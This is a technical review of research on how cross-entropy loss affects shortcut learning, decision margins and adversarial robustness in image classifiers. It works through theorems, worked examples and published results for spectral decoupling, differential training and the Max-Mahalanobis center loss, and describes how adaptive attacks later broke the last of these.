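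Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyzed wide networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters. They proved that when the learning of two features is coupled, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the network's final response to the other. They list excessive invariance among the consequences and cite Jacobsen and colleagues' conclusion about cross-entropy. With the square loss, by contrast, a network in this almost linear setting can learn each independent direction in the data at its own rate.

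Their remedy, "spectral decoupling", adds a penalty on the squared size of the logits, so that the network cannot become extremely confident from one feature alone. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour usually agreed with the label in training and usually disagreed with it in testing. With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network trained with cross-entropy alone reached 23.7% and the penalised one 68.4%, though they chose the penalty's settings with access to the test conditions. When they removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, both networks did equally badly, so the penalised network still used colour. It had learned the shapes as well, which is what Jacobsen and colleagues wanted from their own loss, and it did so without being invertible.

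Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give a different explanation, which applies even to a linear classifier with fewer parameters than training examples. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and 300 features. One feature always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The rest are noise. They trained the classifier on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy and tested it on data in which the shortcut had the same sign as the label in only 10% of examples. The classifier got every training example right, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%.

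The classifier relies on the shortcut because training favours wide margins. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest example. The shortcut moves examples ten times as far apart as the reliable feature does, so a boundary that relies on it can have a wider margin. The shortcut is wrong on 10% of the training examples, and the classifier gets those right by memorising their noise.

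Puli and colleagues also prove that in this setting, a linear classifier whose outputs have the same magnitude on every training example must rely on the perfect feature alone. Such outputs minimize the square loss with targets of +1 and −1, so replacing cross-entropy with that loss is enough to fix the problem here. Cross-entropy shares the fault with every loss that has an exponential tail, since they all lead to the same boundary. The guarantee does not extend to most deep networks, because they have enough parameters to produce outputs of equal magnitude in many different ways.

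On real data, Puli and colleagues tested four versions of cross-entropy, including spectral decoupling, modified to discourage very large outputs. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as landbirds photographed over water.

| Dataset and task | Cross-entropy, % | Four modified losses, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds (waterbird or landbird) | 70.8 | 75.9–80.5 |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 72.8 | 79.4–82.8 |
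| CivilComments (toxic comment or not) | 60.1 | 67.8–69.9 |

Every modified loss beat cross-entropy on every dataset, which is better evidence against cross-entropy on natural images than Jacobsen and colleagues' experiments provide. But the gains are moderate, and each figure is an average over only two training runs. Earlier, on the same CelebA task, Pezeshki and colleagues had reported that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. Puli and colleagues got a similar 81.4% with the same method, but their cross-entropy network reached 72.8% because they had also tuned its learning rate and weight decay. Those two settings alone could change cross-entropy's result by more than 20 points, more than twice what any of the four modified losses added after tuning.

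## The argument that cross-entropy leaves the decision boundary too close to the data

Nar and colleagues argue that cross-entropy leaves the decision boundary much closer to the training data than it has to be. This is nearly the opposite of the argument by Puli and colleagues, who blame shortcuts on a preference for wide margins. Both arguments build on a theorem about linear classifiers that Soudry and colleagues proved. On its own, the theorem suggests that cross-entropy is good for margins, but Nar and colleagues base their objection on how gradient descent treats the bias term.

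### The boundary that gradient descent approaches

A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x + b$ and classifies $x$ by the sign of that score. The weights $w$ set the direction of the boundary, and the bias $b$ shifts it away from the origin. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \|w\|$.

Leave the bias out for now, and multiply each input by its label, ±1, as before. On separable data the weights grow without limit, so in the long run only their direction matters. Soudry and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps of gradient descent

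$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w^\top x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. If the nearest training point has a score of exactly 1, it lies $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so the shortest such $w$ gives the widest margin. The vector $\hat w$ is the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximises the margin explicitly. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the same boundary, although nothing in the loss mentions margins.

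This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the scores are large, an example with score $s$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-s}$. Suppose two examples have scores of 1 and 2. If the weights grow tenfold, the scores become 10 and 20, and the nearer example contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as the other. Eventually the points nearest the boundary contribute almost all of each update. The weights then become a positive combination of those points, which is the condition that defines the SVM solution.

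The theorem covers almost every separable dataset and any smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail, but it depends on the optimiser. When Soudry and colleagues trained with Adam instead of gradient descent, the weights settled in a different direction. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a learning problem where adaptive methods, the family that includes Adam, find a qualitatively less robust solution than plain gradient descent does.

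Convergence is also very slow. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the gap between the current margin and the best one falls only like $1/\log t$. The margin may therefore still be growing when the training loss is practically zero.

### What the bias costs

To include a bias, Soudry and colleagues append a constant 1 to every input, which makes $b$ one more weight. Gradient descent then heads for the solution that minimises

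$$\|w\|^2 + b^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n (w^\top x_n + b) \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

where $y_n$ is the label. A true SVM minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone. The size of the bias has no effect on the margin, so the extra term $b^2$ can only do harm: it can make a longer $w$, and hence a narrower margin, worth accepting in exchange for a smaller $b$.

Two training points are enough to see this. Put a positive example at (11, 1) and a negative one at (9, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 10$, with a margin of 1. It needs weights (1, 0) and a bias of −10, for a total of $1 + 0 + 100 = 101$. Weights (1, −5) with a bias of −5 give the same two scores, +1 and −1, for a total of only 51. That is the minimum, so gradient descent tends to the boundary

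$$x_1 - 5x_2 - 5 = 0,$$

which passes $1/\sqrt{26}$, or about 0.196, from each point. The margin is a fifth of what it could be.

The second coordinate is 1 in both training points, just like the constant input that carries the bias. If the second coordinate's weight and the bias both start at zero, gradient descent gives them the same update at every step, so each ends up supplying half of the required offset of −10. The boundary still correctly crosses the line $x_2 = 1$, where the data lie, at $x_1 = 10$, but it is tilted. An attacker who starts at (11, 1) can reach it by moving 0.04 to the left and 0.19 upwards, almost entirely in a direction in which the training data never vary.

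Theorem 1 of Nar and colleagues generalises this. Suppose that two separable classes lie in an affine subspace, meaning a flat set such as a line or plane that need not pass through the origin. Then there are perpendicular unit vectors $r_k$ along which the training points never vary, so that $r_k^\top x_n = \Delta_k$ for every $n$. Let $\gamma$ be the best possible margin, and let $(w, b)$ be the solution that gradient descent approaches, scaled so that the nearest point has a score of ±1. The theorem is

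$$\text{margin} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2} + b^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}}.$$

For the proof, start from the standard conditions for a constrained minimum. They provide multipliers $\alpha_n \ge 0$, which are zero for all but the nearest points, such that

$$w = \sum_n \alpha_n y_n x_n, \qquad b = \sum_n \alpha_n y_n.$$

Taking the dot product of $w$ with $r_k$ gives $\sum_n \alpha_n y_n \Delta_k$, which is $b\Delta_k$. So $w$ splits into two perpendicular parts,

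$$w = u + b\sum_k \Delta_k r_k, \qquad \|w\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + b^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to every $r_k$. The part along the $r_k$ adds the same constant to the score of every training point, so $u$ with an adjusted bias separates the classes exactly as well as $w$ does. It therefore satisfies the constraints of the true SVM, whose shortest solution has length $1/\gamma$, and $\|u\|$ cannot be smaller than that. The margin is $1/\|w\|$, which gives the bound. In the two-point example, $\gamma = 1$, $b = -5$ and $\Delta = 1$, and the margin equals the bound.

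Nar and colleagues remark that the problem gets worse as the dimension of the data's subspace falls, because there are then more directions $r_k$ and the sum of the $\Delta_k^2$ could become very large. Their conclusion would follow if $b$ stayed the same, but $b$ also depends on the offsets $\Delta_k$. The number of directions doesn't matter in itself, because the sum is the squared distance from the origin to the subspace.

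To see what a larger offset does, move the two training points to $(a+1, D)$ and $(a-1, D)$. The best margin is still 1. The second weight and the bias must now satisfy $w_2 D + b = -a$, and the cheapest way to do so is

$$b = -\frac{a}{1+D^2}, \qquad w_2 = -\frac{aD}{1+D^2}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{a^2D^2}{(1+D^2)^2}}}.$$

With $a = 10$ this gives:

| Offset $D$ | Bias | Second weight | Margin |
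|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −9.90 | −0.99 | 0.711 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.196 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | 0.316 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.99 | 0.711 |
| 100 | −0.001 | −0.10 | 0.995 |

The damage to the margin is greatest at $D = 1$ and fades as $D$ grows, because a large constant coordinate can act as the bias with a tiny weight, which barely tilts the boundary. For any fixed nonzero $D$, the margin worsens without limit as $a$ grows, where $a$ is the distance from the origin to the midpoint between the classes along the direction that separates them.

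Centring the data restores the margin to 1 in the two-point example, because subtracting the mean, (10, 1), moves the points to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which need no bias. Centring can still leave the margin too small, especially when one class is much larger than the other. If a hundred positive examples lie at 1 on a line and a single negative one lies at −100, the mean is already zero, but gradient descent tends to a boundary at −1 instead of −49.5, with a margin of 2 instead of 50.5. A more direct remedy is to raise the learning rate for the bias. Appending a constant 100 instead of 1 effectively multiplies that rate by 10,000, and in the two-point example it restores the margin to almost exactly 1.

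None of these remedies changes the loss, and a new loss would not necessarily help. When there are more weights than examples, gradient descent on the square loss, started from zero, converges to the smallest weights that fit the targets exactly. For the points (11, 1) and (9, 1) with targets +1 and −1, those weights are again (1, −5) with a bias of −5, so the square loss produces the same tilted boundary, with the same margin of 0.196. Theorem 1 identifies a real flaw, but in this example it comes from how gradient descent treats the bias.

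### From linear classifiers to networks

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier that takes the outputs of the penultimate layer as its inputs. Nar and colleagues call these outputs features. To apply their theorem to the last layer, they need to show that the features of the training images occupy few dimensions.

They trained a four-layer convolutional network on two CIFAR-10 classes. With gradient descent and momentum, the features lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With Adam, or with batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's outputs during training), 20 of 84 principal components accounted for almost all the variance. They also proved that the features have rank at most 1 if the penultimate layer is linear and its weights start at zero, because every update to that layer's weight matrix then points along the last layer's weight vector, whose direction never changes.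 Practitioners normally start from random weights, so the experiment is more informative than the proof.

Under the theorem, however, low rank alone does not imply a poor margin. Features of rank 1 all lie on a line through the origin, so every offset $\Delta_k$ is zero and the bound is just $\gamma$, the best possible margin. The weight matrix in the proof also maps every image to that line, so an attacker cannot move the features off it by altering an image. Features of rank 2 can have a nonzero offset, but only if they lie on a line that misses the origin. Connecting low rank to a poor margin would also require measuring the offset and the bias. Even then, a narrow margin between features need not mean a narrow one between images, because the output of the earlier layers might barely change when the image does.

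If the main problem were a boundary tilted into unused directions, projecting the images onto the few directions in which they vary should improve robustness. Nar and colleagues cite work by Marzi and colleagues in which it did. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which reducing the dimension of the data did not improve robustness, and treats this as a puzzle that any theory of this kind has to solve.

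### Differential training

The remedy that Nar and colleagues propose is to train on pairs. With $x_i$ for the examples of one class and $y_j$ for those of the other, the loss for a linear classifier is

$$\sum_i \sum_j \log\left(1 + e^{-w^\top (x_i - y_j)}\right).$$

The bias and anything constant across the training data cancel in the difference $x_i - y_j$. Soudry and colleagues' theorem then applies to the differences, so gradient descent approaches the true SVM direction. The trainer sets the bias afterwards to place the boundary midway between the nearest scores of the two classes. In the two-point example, the only difference is (2, 0), so the weights point along (1, 0), the bias is −10 times the first weight, and the margin is 1.

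Two classes of 5,000 images each make 25 million pairs, but the network needed only a few per cent of them to reach about the same test accuracy as with cross-entropy.

For a deep network, the obvious step is to replace $x_i$ and $y_j$ with their features. Nar and colleagues tried this, and it did not give a large margin between images. They suggest that the loss does nothing to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most by which the layers can magnify a change in the input. So they switched to a squared version, where $s(x)$ is the last layer's score for an image without the bias:

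$$\sum_i \sum_j \big( s(x_i) - s(y_j) - 1 \big)^2.$$

This result seriously weakens the original explanation. The logistic loss on pairs removes exactly the fault that the theorem describes, so it should have worked if the explanation were right, but it failed. The version that worked also replaced the logarithm with a square. Nar and colleagues partly explain its success by citing earlier work suggesting that gradient descent on squared error tends to find networks with a smaller Lipschitz constant, which has nothing to do with pairs or the bias.

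In fact, the pairs contribute very little to the squared version. Take $n$ images in each class. Let $V$ be the sum of squared deviations of the scores from their own class's mean, and let $g$ be the gap between the two class means. Multiplying out the sum gives

$$n\big[\, V + n(g-1)^2 \,\big].$$

With targets of +½ and −½ and the best possible bias, the ordinary square loss equals $V + \tfrac{n}{2}(g-1)^2$. Apart from an overall factor, the differential training loss differs from it only in how heavily it weights the gap. A network trained with the ordinary square loss would therefore have been the natural control for differential training, but the published comparison is only with cross-entropy.

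That comparison used CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and horses and a four-layer convolutional network. Both training methods classified every training image correctly. On unaltered test images, accuracy was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training. Nar and colleagues attacked both networks with PGD at increasing perturbation sizes. PGD found adversarial examples for the cross-entropy network with small perturbations, but for most test images it failed against the differentially trained one. Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack gave similar results. The differentially trained network also did almost as well on attacked test images as on attacked training images, whereas Schmidt and colleagues had found a large drop for adversarially trained networks.

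Logit scale probably does not explain the difference. The squared loss keeps the gap between the two classes' scores near 1, which is too small to make an attack's gradients vanish, and large logits in the cross-entropy network would have made that network look more robust than it was. Other kinds of gradient masking are still possible. The squared loss is lowest when every member of a class gets the same score, and a network could achieve that with scores that are nearly constant around each class and change sharply in between, which would leave a gradient attack little gradient to follow. Both attacks were standard implementations that were not adapted to the new loss. The experiment also covered only planes and horses, which are easy to tell apart, and not the full ten-class problem.

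No other group seems to have published a test of differential training, so the result rests on one network and one pair of classes. Nar and colleagues also make a much weaker claim than their title suggests. They write that the problem of poor margins is "not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss" and that other well-known losses will probably fail too. They argue that when the features have few dimensions, any loss that depends only on the scores leaves some directions of the weights unpenalised, and gradient descent can drift along them.

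### What slow convergence costs

Even without a problem with the bias, the margin could be poor because training stops too early. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove that the logarithmic rate also holds for a very small nonlinear network. It has one input, $x$, and two neurons:

$$\Phi(x) = [w_1 x + b_1]_+ - [w_2 x + b_2]_+,$$

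where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The training set is a negative example at −1 and a positive one at +1, so the best threshold is 0 and the best margin is 1. They use the exponential loss, $e^{-s}$ for a correct-class score of $s$, which has the same tail as cross-entropy with two classes.

Late in training, the threshold sits at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, while the denominator grows only like $\ln t$. The shortfall from the best margin therefore shrinks like $1/\ln t$. Since $\ln t^2 = 2\ln t$, halving the shortfall requires squaring the number of steps. For example, training must run for about a trillion steps to halve the shortfall it had after a million.

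Whether this matters depends on how large the shortfall is to begin with. For one range of starting weights, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that

$$x^* \ge \frac{1}{25 + 5\ln(1 + 4\eta t)}$$

after a short initial period, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.3$ and a million steps, the right-hand side is about 0.01, so the proof guarantees a loss of only about 1% of the margin.

The numerator is larger in their simulations. Of 10,000 random starts, 2,368 learned to classify both points, and in more than a tenth of those the numerator settles at 1 or higher. With a numerator of 1, getting within 0.01 of the best margin requires a denominator of about 100, and therefore roughly $e^{100}$ steps, which is more than $10^{43}$. But by the same formulas, that network is already within about a tenth of the best margin after a million steps. Losing a tenth of the margin would not explain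 why ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 fail on practically every image when perturbations are limited to 8/255, while adversarially trained ones get roughly half right.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster. That is plausible, and with many inputs the shortfall could be much bigger than in their example. In some settings, the limiting solution is also fragile, so no amount of training would help.

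However, *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that a linear classifier turns roughly towards the maximum-margin direction much sooner than the logarithmic rate implies. In the paper's simulations, the direction settles while the weights are still growing slowly. But if the inputs have length at most 1 and the best margin is 0.04, the proof guarantees a cosine of only about 0.2 between the classifier's current direction and the maximum-margin direction.

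Haldar and colleagues explain why the delay might be worse on real data. Wing length separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird's wings are shorter than those of some insects. A beak distinguishes hummingbirds from insects, but this feature varies much less than wing length. Gradient descent has to use a step small enough for the feature that varies most, so it learns slowly from the others. In their model, the number of steps needed to learn from a low-variance feature grows with the square of the ratio of the two features' spreads, so a feature that varies a thirtieth as much takes about 900 times as many steps. Until the classifier learns to use the beak, it relies on wing length and draws its boundary too close to the hummingbirds.

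They tested this by training ordinary networks on unaltered images for far longer than usual. After 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, a network trained with cross-entropy and Adam reached a robust accuracy of about 60% under PGD at 8/255, compared with the 47% they quote for adversarial training. This would mean that longer training is enough to make cross-entropy networks robust, but they attacked with PGD alone. In their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments, the training loss was close to zero after about ten passes, and further training with cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits. Robust accuracy that rises steadily over thousands of passes could therefore reflect a failing attack instead of a widening margin. Dividing the logits by a constant before attacking would be an easy first check.

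*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) gives more careful evidence that the training schedule matters. Lyu and Li studied networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of a constant when all the weights are multiplied by that constant, such as ReLU networks without biases. They define a normalised margin, which is the smallest gap in the training set between the correct class's score and the highest other score, divided by the same power of the weights' norm, so that scaling up the logits alone cannot raise it. They prove that, once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases under gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

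They then trained the same kind of convolutional network on MNIST twice with cross-entropy. At a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, to compensate for the shrinking gradient, the margin reached about 0.0012, more than six times as much. Both training and test images also ended up noticeably farther from the boundary, though test accuracy hardly changed. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* likewise finds that the exponential and logistic losses allow much larger step sizes in linear classifiers. So a good part of the slowness comes from the usual constant learning rate, which can be changed without giving up cross-entropy.

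### The closest point and the average point

All of these results concern the minimum margin, the distance from the boundary to the single closest training point. Robust accuracy depends on how many points the attacker cannot push across the boundary, and either measure can rise while the other falls.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a linear classifier with logistic loss to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The minimum margin rose towards the SVM's, as the theorem predicts, but the average margin dropped sharply in the first few passes and kept falling after the classifier labelled every training image correctly. The average margin on test images also fell.

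This is expected because, when training starts from zero weights, every example has the same influence on the first step. Ignoring the bias, that step therefore points in the direction that maximizes the average signed distance to the boundary. Later steps depend more and more on the few digits near the boundary, and the boundary rotates away from them and closer to the others. Reaching the maximum-margin boundary sooner would therefore make a typical image easier to attack, which is the opposite of what Nar and colleagues assume.

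Wu and Yu report the same trend for nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10, where they could only estimate the distances. This trend conflicts with the improvement that Lyu and Li saw with longer training, and neither set of experiments explains the conflict. The experiments differ in their networks, training schedules and methods of measuring the distance to the boundary.

Wu and Yu added two penalties to the ordinary training loss to raise the average margin. One limits how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, and the other penalizes a small average margin in the penultimate layer. The table gives their results for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, under PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.4.

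| Training | Accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % | Average margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary loss | 54.04 | 9.95 | 0.17 |
| With the limit on magnification | 50.09 | 32.62 | 0.45 |
| With both penalties | 50.36 | 35.67 | 0.54 |

Some of their other figures look unreliable. One MNIST network's robust accuracy barely falls, from 97.9% to 97.3%, when the limit rises from 0.5 to 2.0, which suggests that the attack was failing. The CIFAR-10 figures fall steadily as the limit grows, as expected. On CIFAR-10, limiting magnification accounts for most of the improvement, and rewarding a wide margin between features adds only about three points of robust accuracy. This fits the failure of the logistic version of differential training, which widened the gap between features without limiting magnification.

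## The argument that softmax cross-entropy scatters a network's features

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue that robustness requires the features of a class (the outputs of the penultimate layer) to be close together, but that softmax cross-entropy lets them spread out. They propose a loss that pulls them together. In their tests, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 3.6% to 24.8% without adversarial training. Better attacks later reduced the robust accuracy of networks trained this way to practically zero.

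### What the softmax leaves free

Softmax cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit changes nothing. Write $f$ for the feature vector of an image and $z_k = w_k^\top f + b_k$ for the logits that the last layer computes from it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k (w_k - w_y).$$

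With ten classes, this gradient is always a combination of nine difference vectors. A network may have hundreds of features, but the loss does not push them in any direction perpendicular to those nine vectors. Within the space the nine vectors span, it keeps pushing the features outward, because a bigger logit gap always lowers the loss.

An example with two classes and two features illustrates this. The correct class has weight vector (1, 0), the other has (−1, 0), and there are no biases. The last column gives half the squared distance from the features to a fixed point, here (1, 0), which is the kind of loss Pang and colleagues prefer.

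| Feature vector | Cross-entropy | Half the squared distance to (1, 0) |
|---|---:|---:|
| (1, 0) | 0.127 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 0.127 | 12.5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.000045 | 8 |
| (5, 5) | 0.000045 | 20.5 |

Cross-entropy rewards moving to the right and is indifferent to moving up or down. The distance loss penalises both.

### Measuring how densely features lie

To make the complaint precise, Pang and colleagues define the sample density near a feature vector as the number of training images whose features fall in a small region, divided by the region's volume:

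$$\mathrm{SD}(f) = \frac{\Delta N}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Delta B)}.$$

They define the region $\Delta B$ as everything between the contours where the loss equals $c$ and $c + \Delta c$. They assume that the density hardly varies along a contour, reasoning that lowering the loss is the only thing that moves the features during training.

The next step is to find the contours. Setting the cross-entropy equal to $c$ and rearranging gives

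$$\log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k} - z_y = \log(e^c - 1).$$

The sum has no simple shape, so they replace its logarithm with the largest wrong logit, $z_r$, where $r$ is the strongest rival class. This is off by at most $\log(K-1)$, or about 2.2 with ten classes, and the error is largest when all the wrong classes tie. The contour becomes

$$z_y - z_r = -\log(e^c - 1).$$

When the logits are linear in the features, this is a plane. The region between two parallel planes has infinite volume, so the formula gives no useful density. Pang and colleagues conclude that ordinary cross-entropy does not explicitly supervise how densely the features are packed.

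They get a formula by widening the family of losses. Let each logit be

$$z_k = -\sigma_k \|f - \mu_k\|^2 + B_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is a centre for class $k$ and $\sigma_k$ controls how fast the logit falls with distance from it. Ordinary cross-entropy is the special case in which every $\sigma_k$ is 1 and $\mu_k$ is half the weight vector. If $\sigma_y = \sigma_r$, the squared terms cancel in $z_y - z_r$ and the contour is flat again. If they differ, it is a sphere of radius $R$, with

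$$R^2 = B + \frac{\log(e^c - 1)}{\sigma_y - \sigma_r},$$

where $B$ doesn't depend on $c$. Their Theorem 1 then gives the density as

$$\mathrm{SD}(f) \propto \frac{N_{y,r}\; \varphi\!\left(\frac{c - \bar c}{s}\right)}{s\, R^{\,d-1}}.$$

Here $N_{y,r}$ is the number of training images of class $y$ whose strongest rival is $r$, $d$ is the number of features, and $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve. The theorem assumes that the losses of these images follow a bell curve with mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$.

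If $\sigma_y < \sigma_r$, then as the loss approaches zero, $R$ goes to infinity and the density goes to zero, so the features of the images that the network classifies best are the most thinly spread. $R$ grows slowly, because $R^2$ grows only in proportion to $|\log c|$. Pang and colleagues also note that batch normalisation stops the features from moving to infinity in practice. If $\sigma_y > \sigma_r$, the loss cannot fall below a certain positive value.

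But the theorem requires $\sigma_y \neq \sigma_r$, so it doesn't cover ordinary cross-entropy, the loss that nearly everyone uses. It applies to variants such as the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss, in which the network learns a separate spread for each class. For ordinary cross-entropy, the analysis shows only that nothing in the loss encourages dense features. They might become dense anyway, since the optimiser and the earlier layers also affect where features lie, as with the two-dimensional features that Nar and colleagues found.

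A second complaint about the softmax is weaker. Pang and colleagues treat the small size of $N_{y,r}$ as a limit on the density. It averages $N/K^2$ for $N$ training images and $K$ classes, which is fewer than two images on ImageNet. But much of this shortage comes from the way the theorem counts images. It includes only those with one particular rival but divides by the volume around the whole sphere, even though images with other rivals lie on other parts of the true contour.

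### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The proposed replacement is the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, or MMC. It drops the softmax and penalises the squared distance between an image's features and a fixed centre for its class:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - \mu_y^*\|^2.$$

The trainer chooses the centres before training and never moves them. They all have the same length and point in directions that make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Two centres point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues used ten centres of length 10, which puts each pair about 14.9 apart. The network predicts the class whose centre is nearest to the input's features.

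The centres come from *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018), by Pang, Du and Zhu. For classes whose features form Gaussian clouds, the paper relates a point's expected distance from the boundary between two classes to the distance between their means. Spreading the means out therefore widens the margin, though this margin is between features, not images. The paper's method, MMLDA, still fed the distances into a softmax, so its contours were flat and it left features as free to move along them as ordinary cross-entropy does.

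MMC is essentially the square loss with different targets. Like the MMC centres, the usual one-hot targets for ten classes are equally far from one another. Shifting them so that their mean is zero and enlarging them about 10.5 times produces the same arrangement as the MMC centres. A test of MMC is therefore also a test of a close relative of the square loss with one-hot targets, the most familiar alternative to cross-entropy.

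The contours of MMC are spheres of radius $\sqrt{2c}$ around the class centre, with no approximation. Theorem 2 gives the density

$$\mathrm{SD}(f) \propto \frac{N_y\; \varphi\!\left(\frac{c - \bar c}{s}\right)}{s\, c^{(d-1)/2}},$$

where $N_y$ counts all the training images of class $y$, and $\bar c$ and $s$ now describe their MMC losses. As the loss falls, the density rises steeply.

The proof contains a small error. It takes the thickness of the shell between two contours to be $\Delta c$, but the radius is $\sqrt{2c}$, so the thickness is $\Delta c / \sqrt{2c}$ and the exponent should be $(d-2)/2$. With a hundred features, halving the loss then multiplies the density by $2^{49}$ instead of $2^{49.5}$, if the other terms stay the same. Theorem 1 has the same error, and correcting it makes the density fall even faster as the loss approaches zero.

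The bell-curve assumption matters more. A squared distance cannot be negative, but a bell curve always gives some probability to negative values. The assumption also leads the theorem to predict an infinite density at the centre, whereas the density would level off there if the features formed an ordinary Gaussian cloud. The basic claim doesn't depend on any of this, since a low MMC loss means the features are close to their centre, and there is little volume close to a point.

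### Why dense features were supposed to help

Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one, and suggested that datasets such as CIFAR-10 may be too small. Collecting more images is expensive, but Pang and colleagues reason that a loss can bring the existing images closer together in feature space, giving each one enough neighbours for the network to learn reliable predictions around it.

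The argument is weakest in its step from features to images. Moving the features of 50,000 photographs closer together adds no information about what other photographs look like. Density also doesn't mean much without a scale. If we halve all the features and all the centres, the density rises by a factor of $2^d$, but the decisions and adversarial examples stay the same. An attack depends on how far a small change to the pixels can move the features compared with the distance between the centres. MMC doesn't limit this, because the loss depends only on the features of the training images. Nar and colleagues had the same problem when their logistic loss on pairs of features failed to widen the margin between images.

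### The gains that Pang and colleagues reported

The argument could still be right in practice if networks trained with MMC happened to change smoothly between training images. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 with several losses, using the same optimiser and learning rates, and attacked them with 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a chosen one. The last four rows show networks they trained adversarially with either untargeted or targeted attacks.

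| Training | Accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy plus center loss | 92.8 | 4.3 |
| Large-margin Gaussian mixture | 92.5 | 4.9 |
| MMLDA (fixed centres, softmax) | 92.4 | 9.7 |
| MMC (fixed centres, no softmax) | 92.7 | 24.8 |
| Cross-entropy, adversarial training (targeted) | 83.7 | 47.8 |
| MMC, adversarial training (targeted) | 83.0 | 53.5 |
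| Cross-entropy, adversarial training (untargeted) | 80.9 | 53.9 |
| MMC, adversarial training (untargeted) | 81.8 | 55.0 |

The center loss in the second row also pulls features towards class centres, but those centres move during training. It needs cross-entropy alongside it, because otherwise the features and the centres can all shrink to zero.

The comparison between MMLDA and MMC is the most informative, because both use the same fixed centres and only MMLDA has a softmax. Removing the softmax appeared to add 15 points of robust accuracy without lowering ordinary accuracy. A deeper network, ResNet-110, seemed to benefit even more, with robust accuracy of 31.4% under MMC and 2.9% under cross-entropy.

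Pang and colleagues knew that gradient masking could produce such figures, so they attacked the MMC loss directly. Untargeted PGD moved the features away from the centre of their own class, and targeted PGD moved them towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. Running 100 or 200 steps instead of 50 made no difference.

They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by querying the network at many nearby inputs. Accuracy under 10 steps of untargeted SPSA was 57% with 128 queries per estimate, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. With more queries, accuracy thus approached the 36% they had measured under 10 steps of ordinary PGD, which they took as evidence against gradient masking.

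### Aiming at the centres

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, including MMC, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They first looked at the MMC model's logits. The largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation.

The geometry of the centres explains these numbers. If each logit is minus the squared distance to a centre, an image whose features lie exactly on its class's centre has a logit of 0 for that class and about −222 for each of the other nine. That gap is so wide that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as in the distilled networks.

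Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then used the network's own decision rule. For each wrong class $i$ in turn, they ran an attack that changed the image to minimise

$$\|f(x) - \mu_i^*\|^2,$$

and counted the image as broken if any of these attacks succeeded. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

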